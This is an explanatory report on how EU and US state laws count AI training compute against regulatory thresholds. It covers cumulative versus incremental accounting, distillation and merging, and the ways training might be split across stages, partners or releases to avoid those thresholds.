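# Splitting AI training to stay under compute thresholds, and the rules that prevent it

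## What compute thresholds count and where training can be divided

A compute threshold is an amount of computation used to train an AI model, above which a law presumes risk or imposes duties on the developer. The European Union has two thresholds and California has one. New York and Illinois have enacted the same threshold as California, with duties that begin in 2027. Each law compares its threshold with the model's training compute, the total number of operations used to train it. Developers rarely do all the training at once. They train in stages, sometimes with other firms, and keep changing the model after release, so the total depends on which pieces of work the law adds together. A developer that wanted to stay below a threshold could divide one training effort into pieces that each fall short of it. Most developers who divide their training aren't trying to avoid a threshold, and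 a workable rule has to handle both them and the developers who are.

### Why laws start from computation

Legislators want to identify the few models that might be dangerous, preferably before anyone can misuse them. Training compute suits this purpose because developers know roughly how much they will use before they begin. Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, add that training any model requires compute, that compute can be measured, and that outsiders can verify the amount afterwards. Large amounts also cost millions of dollars, so a high threshold exempts universities and small companies.

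Scaling laws link computation to danger. As compute, data and model size grow together, a model's prediction error falls fairly smoothly. Its abilities improve less smoothly. Early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and then performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 operations. Compute therefore indicates a model's general capability fairly well but predicts particular abilities poorly. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) concludes that a threshold should work as an initial filter. Crossing it brings a model to the regulator's attention, and evaluations of the model then inform the choice of safeguards. Current laws mostly use compute this way, though critics doubt that it deserves even this role.

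### The unit and the usual estimate

The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication in the number format computers use for fractions. FLOP measures an amount of work and is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. Pistillo and colleagues compare FLOP to the distance a car has travelled. The American state laws count "integer or floating-point operations", so training in whole-number arithmetic doesn't lower a developer's count.

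For a language model, engineers usually estimate the total like this:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it processes in training, counted each time they are processed. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Passing the token forward through the model takes about 2 operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how each parameter should change takes about 4 more.

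For a model with 100 billion parameters and 13.3 trillion training tokens, the estimate is 6 × 10^11 × 1.33 × 10^13, or about 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is four-fifths of the EU's upper threshold. The formula assumes that every parameter helps process every token, so if a model activates only some of its parameters for each token, the estimate counts only the active ones. The formula also fits reinforcement learning badly, because the model uses computation to produce answers as well as to learn from them.

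The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) rely on the same proportionality. Compute combines model size and quantity of data in one figure, so the regulator does not need a separate limit for each. The Commission chose 10^23 FLOP as its lower threshold because it is typical of a one-billion-parameter model trained on a large amount of data, which by the formula means about 17 trillion tokens. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the Commission based this choice on eight reference models, which had between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters and used from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The threshold falls in the lower part of that compute range, so it marks this class of models only roughly.

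### What happens in a training run

Weights are the parameters that training adjusts, and they determine how the model turns an input into an output. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training, and anyone who has it can continue training from that point. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, the model acquires general knowledge from a broad dataset. Continued pretraining resumes this kind of training from a checkpoint, with newer data or more data from a chosen field. Fine-tuning uses a smaller, specially prepared dataset to adapt the model to particular tasks or make it follow instructions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers or actions, a person or program scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring ones more likely.

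Training stages are named for their purposes, and no technical break separates them. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, observe that pretraining and fine-tuning use the same fundamental operations and differ only in amount, type of data and effect. The developer decides where each stage ends, and a checkpoint lets training resume months later, on other machines or at another company.

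### The thresholds

The two European thresholds differ in legal weight. The 10^25 threshold is in the AI Act itself. A model above it is presumed to match the capabilities of the most advanced models and so to pose "systemic risk". The provider, meaning the party that develops the model or has it developed and markets it under its own name, may try to rebut the presumption. The 10^23 threshold appears only in the European Commission's guidelines, which are not binding, although the Commission will base its enforcement of the Act on them. This threshold is also only indicative. A model above it does not count as general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, while an unusually versatile model counts even if it is below the threshold. The Commission's *General FAQ* sets out the duties that apply above and below the 10^25 threshold.

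In the United States, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same definition almost word for word. The governor signed the New York amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). All three states reserve their heavier duties for "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

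| Law | Threshold | Status in October 2026 | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, as the Commission's guidelines interpret it | 10^23 FLOP, for models that generate language, or images or video from text | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Likely status as a general-purpose AI model: technical documentation, information for firms that build on the model, a copyright policy, a public summary of training content |
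| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 FLOP | As above | Presumption of systemic risk: notice to the Commission within two weeks, model evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations | In force | A transparency report with each new frontier model; reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days. Large developers also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of risks from internal use |
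| New York, RAISE Act as amended | 10^26 operations | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Much as in California, but with 72 hours for incident reports. Large developers also file a disclosure statement |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | 10^26 operations | Disclosure statements from 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Much as in New York, with a yearly independent audit for large developers |

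Providers of models that reached the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. South Korea's AI Basic Act also bases safety duties on cumulative training compute, but it leaves the figure to a presidential decree.

Older writing on the subject often refers to Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023. It introduced the first working compute threshold, 10^26 operations, and required developers of models above it to report to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order on entering office. No known model had crossed the threshold when Pistillo and Villalobos wrote in January 2025.

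### Cumulative and incremental accounting

A compute threshold means little until the law defines which compute counts, and Pistillo and colleagues found no agreed standard for this. Published estimates of training compute usually cover only the final pretraining run, leaving out test runs and anything the developer did to the model afterwards.

The laws in the table use cumulative accounting, which counts all the compute that went into a model, including that of earlier models whose weights it carries. The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" amount of computation, and the three state laws count the original training run together with later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. Incremental accounting counts only the compute added by the latest run or modification. California nearly adopted an incremental rule in Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in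 2024. Under that bill, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have created a new covered model. Lighter fine-tuning would have produced only a derivative of the old one.

A cumulative total describes the whole model and is the better guide to what it might be able to do, while an incremental figure describes only the contribution of whoever worked on it last. If a start-up makes a small adjustment to someone else's very large model, a cumulative count alone would give the start-up the duties of a frontier laboratory. The Commission avoids this by using an incremental measure, a third of the original model's training compute, to decide when a modifier becomes a provider. But a developer that could count each of its own training stages separately might never reach a threshold.

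### A worked model

In a hypothetical example, a developer trains a model in three stages and the threshold is 10 units. A unit is 10^24 FLOP for the EU's upper threshold and 10^25 FLOP for California's.

| Stage | Compute added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 8 | 8 |
| Continued pretraining | 2.5 | 10.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.5 | 12 |

At the EU scale, the pretraining stage could be the training run estimated above, with 100 billion parameters and 13.3 trillion tokens. No stage reaches 10 units on its own, but together they total 12, which is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in the EU and 1.2 × 10^26 operations in California. The model crosses the threshold towards the end of continued pretraining.

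The duties can start before the running total crosses the threshold. In the EU, the notification period starts when the provider knows that the model will cross it. California's definition of a frontier developer covers a person who has begun training and "intends to use" enough computing power. A developer that planned all 12 units from the outset could fall under either rule while still pretraining.

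There are three places where someone could cut this effort up.

One place to divide training is between stages. The developer treats pretraining, continued pretraining and reinforcement learning as separate projects and compares each with the threshold by itself, so the largest figure it reports is 8. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a similar case, in which a developer has a model below the threshold and wants a better one. Training a replacement from scratch would cross the threshold, but heavy fine-tuning of the existing model might not, if the fine-tuning isn't counted. Their example concerned Executive Order 14110, which left unclear whether fine-tuning counted.

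Training can also be divided between parties. The developer pretrains the model and passes the checkpoint to an affiliate (a company under common control with it) for continued pretraining. A contractor or outside partner then does the reinforcement learning. Each can truthfully say it used no more than 8 units of compute, and perhaps none of them has a record of all the training.

The last place training can be divided is between releases. The developer puts the 8-unit model on the market and follows it with eight updates of half a unit each, all of which look minor beside the original. The fourth update brings the total to exactly 10, which does not cross the threshold because all these laws require a figure greater than the threshold. The fifth update crosses it, although it is the same size as the others.

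### Ordinary staged training and avoidance

All three patterns are common among developers who have given no thought to thresholds. Pretraining is expensive, so a company does it once and builds several products on the same checkpoint. Specialising a model takes further training stages. Pistillo and Villalobos list fine-tuning for mathematics, for agreement with human preferences and for following instructions, and note that most frontier models go through some form of fine-tuning. A firm may bring in a contractor for expertise it lacks, or share a project with a partner that has spare chips. Developers also update a model to correct faults and bring its information up to date.

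The size of a later training stage is weak evidence of whether a developer is splitting training to stay under a threshold. In the three families of fine-tuned models that Pistillo and Villalobos plot (Bloomz, Flan and Minerva), fine-tuning took less than 10% of the original training compute. The model in the worked example adds 50% after pretraining, which is far more. But those families date from 2022, and three are too few to show reliably what is normal now. The developer may simply have found that a large later stage gave the best return on its money.

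Training a model more efficiently is different from leaving compute out of the count. Pistillo and colleagues cite research estimating that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling the training budget every nine months. A developer that uses such methods to train a model with 9 units of compute, where a rival needs 12, has used only 9 and hidden nothing, even if the two models are equally capable. Any fault lies in where the legislature set the threshold. Cases are harder when the saving comes from an earlier model, as in distillation, where a new model learns from an older one's outputs. It is debatable whether some of the older model's compute then belongs in the total.

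Avoidance is narrower than any of this. It means arranging or labelling the work in order to keep compute that went into a model out of the count. The numbers alone cannot establish it. A developer might stop pretraining at 8 units because it had run out of good data, or because an internal memo set 8 as the ceiling for legal reasons, and the table above would look the same in both cases. Under cumulative accounting, the regulator often does not need to know the reason. The total is 12 units either way, so a developer that staged its training for ordinary reasons has done nothing wrong but owes the same duties as one that hoped to escape them. Motive matters only for arrangements that the counting rules fail to catch.

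## Counting every stage of training

The European Union and California both count an earlier model's compute when a later training run starts from that model's weights, so a developer can't lower its total by splitting a run into stages. If the later run instead starts afresh and learns from text the earlier model generated, the European total leaves out most of the earlier model's compute. A developer with a large unreleased model can therefore end up with a much lower compute total for the model it sells.

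### Runs that inherit weights

The European Commission's guidelines treat all stages of a model's development as part of one model. The model's lifecycle begins at the start of the "large pre-training run", the foundational run on a large amount of data that builds general capabilities. Anything the provider does to the model after that point, or has someone do on its behalf, belongs to the same lifecycle, even if the model is already on the market. Changes by an unconnected firm follow a different rule, the one-third test. The Commission chose this broad definition because providers distil, compress and merge models in an interlinked process, which makes finer boundaries hard to draw.

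The Commission wrote the lifecycle rule mainly to settle how long a provider must keep up its documentation, copyright policy and risk assessments, but the rule also affects the compute count. Article 51 of the AI Act applies the threshold to the cumulative computation used to train a model, so if all the provider's stages make one model, their compute is added together. Under an annex to the guidelines, providers should generally include all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities, particularly any that directly contributes to parameter updates. Continued pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning all update parameters, so their compute counts, however small the amount.

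Under the annex, a provider must also count the compute that trained any existing weights it starts from or combines. Training normally starts from random weights, but a developer can instead start from the weights of an existing model, which is called initialisation, or average the weights of several finished models, which is called merging. Merging itself takes almost no computation, but if a provider merges two models that it trained with 6 units each, the result counts as 12 units. That is above the threshold of 10 in the worked example, although neither original model crossed it.

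Adding up the training totals of models that share an ancestor can count the same computation twice. Suppose two models start from the same 5-unit checkpoint and each adds 1 unit. Their totals of 6 units each sum to 12, but only 7 units of computation took place. The annex has no express rule for this case. Counting each operation once seems the better reading, since the Act refers to the amount of computation used for training, but an auditor can do that only with a record of which checkpoint each model came from.

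The initialisation rule also makes it harder to claim a later start to the lifecycle. The Commission accepts that small experimental runs may come before the large pretraining run, and it lets providers leave exploratory research out of the count if it contributes only knowledge. But if a developer called the first 4 units of its training an experiment and dated the "large" run from the resulting checkpoint, those units would still count, because the main run would start from the experiment's weights.

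California's SB 53 reaches a similar result in one sentence. The total includes compute from the original training run and from "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to "a preceding foundation model". The sentence doesn't mention continued pretraining, but a court could treat it either as part of the original run or as a material modification, and its compute would count either way.

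| Stage of the worked model | Compute | Why it counts in the EU | Why it counts in California | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 8 | It opens the lifecycle | It is the original training run | 8 |
| Continued pretraining | 2.5 | The provider is developing the same model, and the stage starts from existing weights | It is part of the original run or a material modification | 10.5 |
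| Reinforcement learning | 1.5 | The provider is developing the same model | The statute names it | 12 |

Renaming the 10.5-unit model would not help the developer under EU rules. Even if the Commission accepted it as a new model, the initialisation rule would still include the original 8 units in the model's total.

California's wording still leaves a developer two possible arguments. First, the word "other" might imply that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning must also be "material" before they count. The word "any" supports the opposite reading, and a developer could not plausibly call a 2.5-unit stage on an 8-unit model immaterial, but might be able to argue that a much smaller stage is. Second, the clause fits merging badly because it refers to one preceding model, while a merged model has several. A drafter who borrows the clause could add the Commission's wording on combined and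 initialising weights.

The EU AI Act leaves some doubt about whether training after a model's release counts toward its compute total. Recital 111 says cumulative computation includes activities intended to enhance the model "prior to deployment", so a provider might claim that later training is excluded. In its guidelines, the Commission reads the Act more broadly and expects providers to monitor compute throughout the model's lifecycle. This reading fits the article that sets the threshold, which has no such limit, and the recital only gives examples of what is included. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the question.

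The Commission expects providers to estimate their cumulative compute before the large pretraining run, when they allocate their computing resources. For all 12 units of the worked model, the developer would report 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, to two significant figures, and describe how it made the estimate. If it had planned only the first 8 units, it would have to keep monitoring its actual and expected use in case later stages took the total past 10 units.

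Paragraph numbers are worth checking before citing these rules, and the annex heading, A.1, is a safer reference. The Commission approved the text quoted here in July 2025 as C(2025) 5045 and reportedly adopted the final version, with different numbering, on 19 November 2025 as C(2025) 7719. Several cross-references in the July text are also wrong. They point to paragraph 115, which concerns enforcement dates, for the definition of "training compute", which is in paragraph 118.

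### Runs that inherit outputs

In distillation, engineers call the new model the student and the older one the teacher, while the Commission calls the older one the parent. Pistillo and Villalobos group distillation with two methods from reinforcement learning. In kickstarting, trained systems demonstrate a task to a student that learns it from scratch and may surpass them. In reincarnation, a developer uses previously trained systems to train a new one faster. Developers distil for ordinary commercial reasons, chiefly to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run.

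If the student takes no weights from the teacher, the initialisation rule does not apply. The Commission counts the computation that produced the teacher's outputs but not the computation that produced the teacher. Its lists of included and excluded compute come to this:

| Compute | In the cumulative total? | Reason or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the model's own parameters | Yes | No minimum amount |
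| Training weights that the provider merges or starts from | Yes | Applies to merging, averaging and initialisation |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public | Yes | Includes the samples the provider throws away |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | No | It may be indistinguishable from other public data |
| Training a parent model for distillation | No | Applies even when a model is its own parent |
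| Training reward models and value functions | No | Applies even when the auxiliary model is the model itself |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) | No | Only if purely diagnostic |
| Exploratory research and failed data experiments | No | They help only through lessons that people learn |
| Recomputing activations | No | The purpose is to save memory |

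Reward models score a model's answers during reinforcement learning, and value functions estimate how well an unfinished attempt will turn out. Activations are intermediate results that are used again to calculate changes to the parameters. Engineers often discard them and recalculate them later.

The Commission illustrates the rule on discarded samples with the example of a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The provider must count the compute used to generate all 100, because it needed all of them to find the 10. Without this rule, a provider could use a lot of compute to find good training data but report only the compute used to train on it.

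Excluding the parent has larger effects. Suppose a developer trains a teacher with 500 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, this takes 3 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the EU's upper threshold. The developer never releases the teacher, but uses it to generate one trillion tokens of training text. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, about 2 operations per parameter, so the text takes 10^24 FLOP. The developer then trains a student with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, including the generated ones, which takes another 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

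The student's cumulative total is 7 × 10^24 FLOP, 30% below the threshold. Including the teacher's training would raise it to 3.7 × 10^25. If the developer published the generated text, the public-data exclusion as worded would remove 10^24 from the student's total, leaving 6 × 10^24. The Commission made that exclusion because providers may be unable to tell synthetic text from other public text. A provider can identify text it generated itself, so a drafter could limit the exclusion to data that other parties generated.

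The Commission doesn't say why it leaves the parent out, but there are reasonable arguments for doing so. A firm that learns from someone else's model usually doesn't know how much compute that model took. One teacher may also serve dozens of students, and the full 3 × 10^25 would be added to each student's total even if it had learned only a narrow skill. Neither argument is very convincing when the student is a general-purpose model and belongs to the same provider as the teacher, because that provider has all the compute figures.

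A defender of the guidelines could reply that the developer may owe duties for the teacher itself. If the developer meant to sell the teacher when training began, it had to notify the Commission as soon as it knew that the model would cross 10^25, and a later decision to keep the model private doesn't remove that duty. Whether the developer owes these duties is less clear if it never intended to release the teacher, because the Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

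The Commission treats some internal use as placing on the market, for example when a company runs a model internally and a product or service it offers to others depends on that work. A teacher model that writes the training data for a commercial student might qualify, since the student would not exist in its present form without that data. But the teacher finished its work before anyone bought the product, perhaps in a data centre outside Europe, and the Act's definition requires "supply" on the Union market. The Commission says that its examples need case-by-case assessment. A developer therefore cannot safely assume that its teacher is exempt, and a regulator could not be sure of winning a case against it.

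Even if the reply succeeds, it only brings the teacher into the regime. The student stays at 7 × 10^24 and is not presumed to pose systemic risk. One could also argue that the student is a continuation of the teacher, since the Commission lists distillation among the techniques that make it harder to tell where one model ends and another begins, and treats all later development by the provider as part of the same lifecycle. That argument is stronger for a light adaptation than for the student in the example, which had a large pretraining run of its own and so seems to have begun a new lifecycle. Pistillo and Villalobos, who call the unreleased teacher an "incognito" model, think the route depends heavily on how well regulators verify compute reports and whether they look for models that developers keep in-house.

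The student is no easier to regulate in California than in Europe. A student trained from random values is not obviously a modification of a preceding foundation model, and SB 53 does not mention the generation of training data. But California treats the teacher differently, because the state's definition of a frontier model depends on training and not on release. If the example were ten times larger, the teacher would take 3 × 10^26 operations and the student 7 × 10^25 in all. The teacher would then be a frontier model even before release, and a large developer would have to include it in summaries of risks from internal use. The student would be outside the definition.

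The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered distilled models. It defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute, or one made by applying knowledge distillation to such a model, if the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million. The student in the enlarged example would have qualified easily, because its 7 × 10^25 operations would cost about $70 million at the price Pistillo and Villalobos cite, about $100 million for 10^26 operations. The 2026 amendment replaced this definition with California's, so the version that takes effect in January 2027 has no distillation clause.

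### Two measures of training compute

The guidelines define "training compute" in two ways, and a provider can easily apply the wrong one. For a model without systemic risk, the term means the compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, and the provider compares this amount with the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models. For a model with systemic risk, and for deciding whether a model belongs in that class, the term means the cumulative amount, which includes the compute used to generate non-public synthetic data and everything else marked "yes" in the table above. The provider compares the cumulative amount with the 10^25 threshold.

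In ordinary pretraining on text from the internet, the computation used to update the model is nearly equal to the total used in training. The two figures differ more in reinforcement learning, because the model also uses computation to produce answers. Each attempt at a task, such as a long worked answer to a mathematics problem, is called a rollout. The model may produce many rollouts for each problem and learn from only some of them.

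The 1.5-unit reinforcement-learning stage of the worked model could consist of a 100-billion-parameter model generating 4.5 trillion tokens of rollouts and then learning from one trillion of them. Generating the rollouts takes 2 operations per parameter for each token, or 9 × 10^23 FLOP, and learning takes 6, or 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The stage uses 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP in total, and only 40% of that goes to updating parameters.

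The Commission does not mention rollouts by name. The structure of the annex suggests that they count toward the cumulative measure but not the narrow one, because the Commission lists the generation of synthetic data separately, as part of the cumulative total. On that reading, the cumulative total also includes the attempts that the developer discards. One could instead argue that rollouts belong in the narrow measure because they contribute directly to parameter updates, since the computer calculates each update from them.

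The choice of measure can determine whether a small model counts as general-purpose. A model might have 9 × 10^22 FLOP of pretraining and a reinforcement-learning stage of 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP, divided in the same proportions as before. The narrow measure gives 9.6 × 10^22 and the cumulative measure gives 1.05 × 10^23, so only the cumulative figure exceeds the 10^23 threshold. The threshold is only indicative, but the provider still needs to know which figure to compare with it.

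At the upper threshold, the danger is that a provider undercounts by mistake. If it applies the 6 × parameters × tokens formula only to the tokens the model trained on, it will leave out most of the compute in a reinforcement-learning stage. Suppose the model in the worked example had 8 units of pretraining followed directly by 3 units of reinforcement learning. The correct total would be 11, but counting only pretraining and the learning steps of reinforcement learning would give 9.2, which is below the threshold. An auditor who sees a large reinforcement-learning stage should ask how many tokens the model generated as well as how many it trained on.

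A provider that estimates compute from chip usage will count the rollouts, provided it includes the machines that generated them. It may also count recomputed activations, which the Commission allows it to leave out. Full recomputation repeats the forward pass, adding about 2 operations per parameter to the usual 6. Low-precision arithmetic doesn't change the total, since the Commission counts every operation equally.

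It is less certain whether the compute used to run a reward model counts. The annex excludes the compute that trains such a model but does not list the compute that runs it to score answers. That compute probably counts under the Commission's general rule, since the scores help to improve the model. SB 53 has only one measure of compute. Its reference to computing for reinforcement learning most naturally covers rollouts, though the statute does not define where that computing begins and ends. Neither law counts the compute used to answer customers after release as training.

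### The proposed 15% floor

Pistillo and Villalobos published their proposals in January 2025, before the Commission's guidelines and SB 53. They considered a fully cumulative rule for the United States but rejected it as impractical. Fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as pretraining, and almost anyone can do it. At the time, Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, listed over a million models, including more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama. Pistillo and Villalobos therefore wanted to distinguish ordinary fine-tuning from what they call disguised retraining. They proposed counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the compute that trained the original model, "in one instance or in the aggregate".

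The figure comes from a scaling law that researchers at DeepMind published in 2022 with a model called Chinchilla. Pistillo and Villalobos take a model's error, or loss, to fall in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15. They estimate that the loss varies by about 1% through chance, so that an improvement has to reach about 2% before one can be 95% confident that it is real. The remaining question is how much the compute must grow for the loss to fall to 98% of its old value:

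growth in compute = 0.98^(-1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

That is an increase of 14.4%, which they round up to 15% to avoid false positives.

The calculation is correct, but the result depends heavily on its inputs. With an exponent of 0.10 instead of 0.15, a 2% improvement would take 22% more compute. With the original exponent, a 1% improvement would take 7% more. The Chinchilla formula also includes a constant part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, and the exponent of about 0.15 applies only to the rest. A 2% fall in the whole loss would therefore take considerably more than 14.4% extra compute.

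A more basic objection is that a model might gain a dangerous new ability without a detectable improvement in average prediction error. The scaling law describes pretraining on broad data, whereas fine-tuning data is selected for a purpose. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite work in which a different training objective drastically improved performance on some tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the pretraining compute. A 15% floor would not count that training. The floor might still be useful as an administrative cut-off, but the statistics do not show that training below it is harmless.

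The floor also leaves a gap just under the threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9.9 × 10^25 operations and then fine-tunes it with another 14%. The true total is about 1.13 × 10^26, which is above the American threshold, but fine-tuning below 15% doesn't count, so the official figure stays at 9.9 × 10^25. The gap is limited, because a model that starts below 10^26 cannot exceed 1.15 × 10^26 unless its fine-tuning is large enough to count. This excess of up to 15% is smaller than the 30% error the Commission tolerates in compute estimates. But the developer in the example knows, without any error in its estimate, that its total is above the threshold, and the rule would still let it report a figure below it.

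A drafter who still wanted the floor would have to specify what the 15% is a percentage of. In the worked model, continued pretraining adds 2.5 units to 8, or 31%, and counts. Reinforcement learning then adds 1.5 units, which is 19% of the original 8 but only 14.3% of the running total of 10.5, so it would not count if the base grew with each addition. The words "in the aggregate" suggest that Pistillo and Villalobos would add both stages together and compare the sum with the original 8, which gives 50%.

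The paper wrongly claims that, with the floor in place, models developed with 1.5 × 10^25 operations would fall within the American threshold of 10^26. Adding 15% to such a model's training compute brings the total to only 1.7 × 10^25, about a sixth of the threshold. A 15% addition reaches the threshold only if the original model used at least about 8.7 × 10^25 operations. The figure of 1.5 × 10^25 is 15% of 10^26, so the paper may have confused the amount of fine-tuning with the size of the original model.

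They argue that regulators could cope because fewer than ten developers were above 1.5 × 10^25 at the time. With the corrected figure there would have been even fewer, which helps their argument but also weakens the reason for having a floor. Under a purely cumulative rule, a small fine-tuning job can take a model over the threshold only if the model was already very close to it, and most of the 80,000 Llama variants would be far below it. For models already over the threshold, the difficulty is how to treat other people's fine-tuning, which the Commission addresses with a separate test for modifiers.

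### The tenfold adjustment for reused models

Pistillo and Villalobos make two proposals for distillation, kickstarting and reincarnation. One is to regulate the student whenever its teacher is above the threshold, whether or not the developer released the teacher. The other is to lower the threshold for reused models to reflect the compute that reuse saves. They estimate that reuse cuts compute by a factor of up to about ten, so the thresholds would fall to 10^24 FLOP in Europe and 10^25 operations in the United States.

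Their evidence for the tenfold figure is mixed:

| Method | Reported comparison |
|---|---|
| Kickstarting | The student matched a system trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps |
| Reincarnation | 10 to 15 times less compute to match the earlier system, 2 to 5 times less to surpass it |
| Distillation: TinyBERT | 7.5 times smaller than its teacher |
| Distillation: DistilBERT | 40% smaller than its teacher |
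| Distillation: MiniMA | 50 times less compute |
| Distillation: the best models in a comparison at equal performance | 60% less compute |

The two results closest to ten come from reinforcement learning, where systems learn particular tasks, and may not carry over to general-purpose language models. The size comparisons are even weaker evidence. If a student is 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, we can work out how much compute it saved only if it is as good as the teacher and we know how much compute an equally good model would take to train from scratch. The last row does compare against training from scratch, and its 60% saving is a factor of 2.5.

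A factor of 2.5 would put the European threshold for distilled models at 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The student model in the earlier example, at 7 × 10^24, would be covered under either this adjustment or the tenfold one. A distilled model of 2 × 10^24 would be covered only under the tenfold adjustment, even though, with a saving of 60%, it would be equivalent to a conventional model of 5 × 10^24, half the ordinary threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos describe the saving as "up to" ten times, but their rule would apply the full tenfold adjustment to every reused model.

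It would also be hard to say when the lower threshold applies, because Pistillo and Villalobos do not set a minimum amount of reuse. A model that took a thousandth of its training text from an older model might face the same threshold as one that took all of it. Pistillo and Villalobos thought the burden would be manageable because fewer than 40 organisations had models above 10^24 FLOP at the end of 2024. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass even the ordinary 10^25 threshold within months.

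The rule based on the teacher is easier to apply, because it requires no estimate of savings. But it would cover even a tiny student, such as a model for a mobile phone, if the teacher was large enough. New York's $5 million minimum avoided this problem. A drafter could combine the teacher rule with a minimum, and regulate a student if it exceeds a modest amount of compute and learned mainly from a teacher that is above the threshold and was trained by the same developer or an affiliate. This would cover the unreleased teacher without requiring outside firms to find out how someone else trained a model.

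Pistillo and Villalobos propose a similar adjustment for model expansion, in which a developer uses a small trained model's parameters as part of a larger model and then trains the larger one. They derive a European threshold of 5 × 10^24 FLOP, or 2 × 10^24 as a cautious alternative, from studies that report savings of between 20% and 76%. The first threshold matches a saving of 50%. A saving of 20% would match a threshold of 8 × 10^24, so a developer that saved only that much would also face a stricter rule than its method justified. All such adjustments are also open to an objection of principle. If the law counts the small model's compute in full, the remaining saving is a real gain in efficiency, and the developer has not left any compute out of the total.

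### What later rules have overtaken

When Pistillo and Villalobos wrote their paper, it was unclear whether the EU's compute total included all fine-tuning or only fine-tuning above some level, and they found nothing in the AI Act on model reuse. The Commission addressed both points six months later. Their discussion of American law focused mainly on Executive Order 14110, which is no longer in force.

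| Proposal of January 2025 | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Count fine-tuning only above 15% | Overtaken. The EU counts every update by the provider, and SB 53 names fine-tuning without a numerical floor |
| Add the small model's compute after model expansion | Covered in the EU by the rule on initialising weights |
| Lower the threshold for expanded models | Not adopted |
| Regulate a student whenever its teacher is above the threshold | Not adopted in the EU, where the parent's compute is excluded. New York dropped a similar clause |
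| Lower the threshold tenfold for reused models | Not adopted |

SB 53 gives no test for when a modification is "material", so an American regulator or court that wanted a number could use the 15% figure. It would need to consider how uncertain the figure's derivation is.

The European counting rules appear not to have changed in 2026. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* describes the first substantive amendment of the AI Act, in force since 27 July 2026, and reports that the provisions on general-purpose models continue as planned. The web page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) listed no amended version at the start of May. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives two 2026 dates for guidelines on general-purpose models, 28 April and 18 July. But it describes the content of the existing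 guidelines, which the Commission published on 18 July 2025, so a mistake over the year is more likely than a new text.

The threshold may change sooner than the method of counting. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, although Bertuzzi found in April that the Commission had not committed to a change. Raising the threshold would not change the lists of included and excluded compute. To include distillation parents in the total, the Commission would have to revise the guidelines, which it can do without new legislation and has said it may do as the technology develops.

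## Attributing training done by affiliates, contractors and partners

Cumulative accounting gives a model's total training compute, but legal duties apply to people and companies. When two parties train the same model in turn, legislators have to decide whose total to compare with the threshold. If a different company carried out each stage of training in the worked example, the finished model would still have used 12 units of compute. Depending on how the companies are related, EU rules may make one company responsible for all 12 units, or may leave no one responsible for a model above the 10-unit threshold.

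### Work done on the provider's behalf

If actor A has actor B develop a model on its behalf and then places the model on the market, the European Commission treats A as the provider. The lifecycle rule applies the same principle to later stages of training. If the developer in the worked model hires a contractor for reinforcement learning, the contractor's 1.5 units count towards the developer's model, even if the two firms share no owners.

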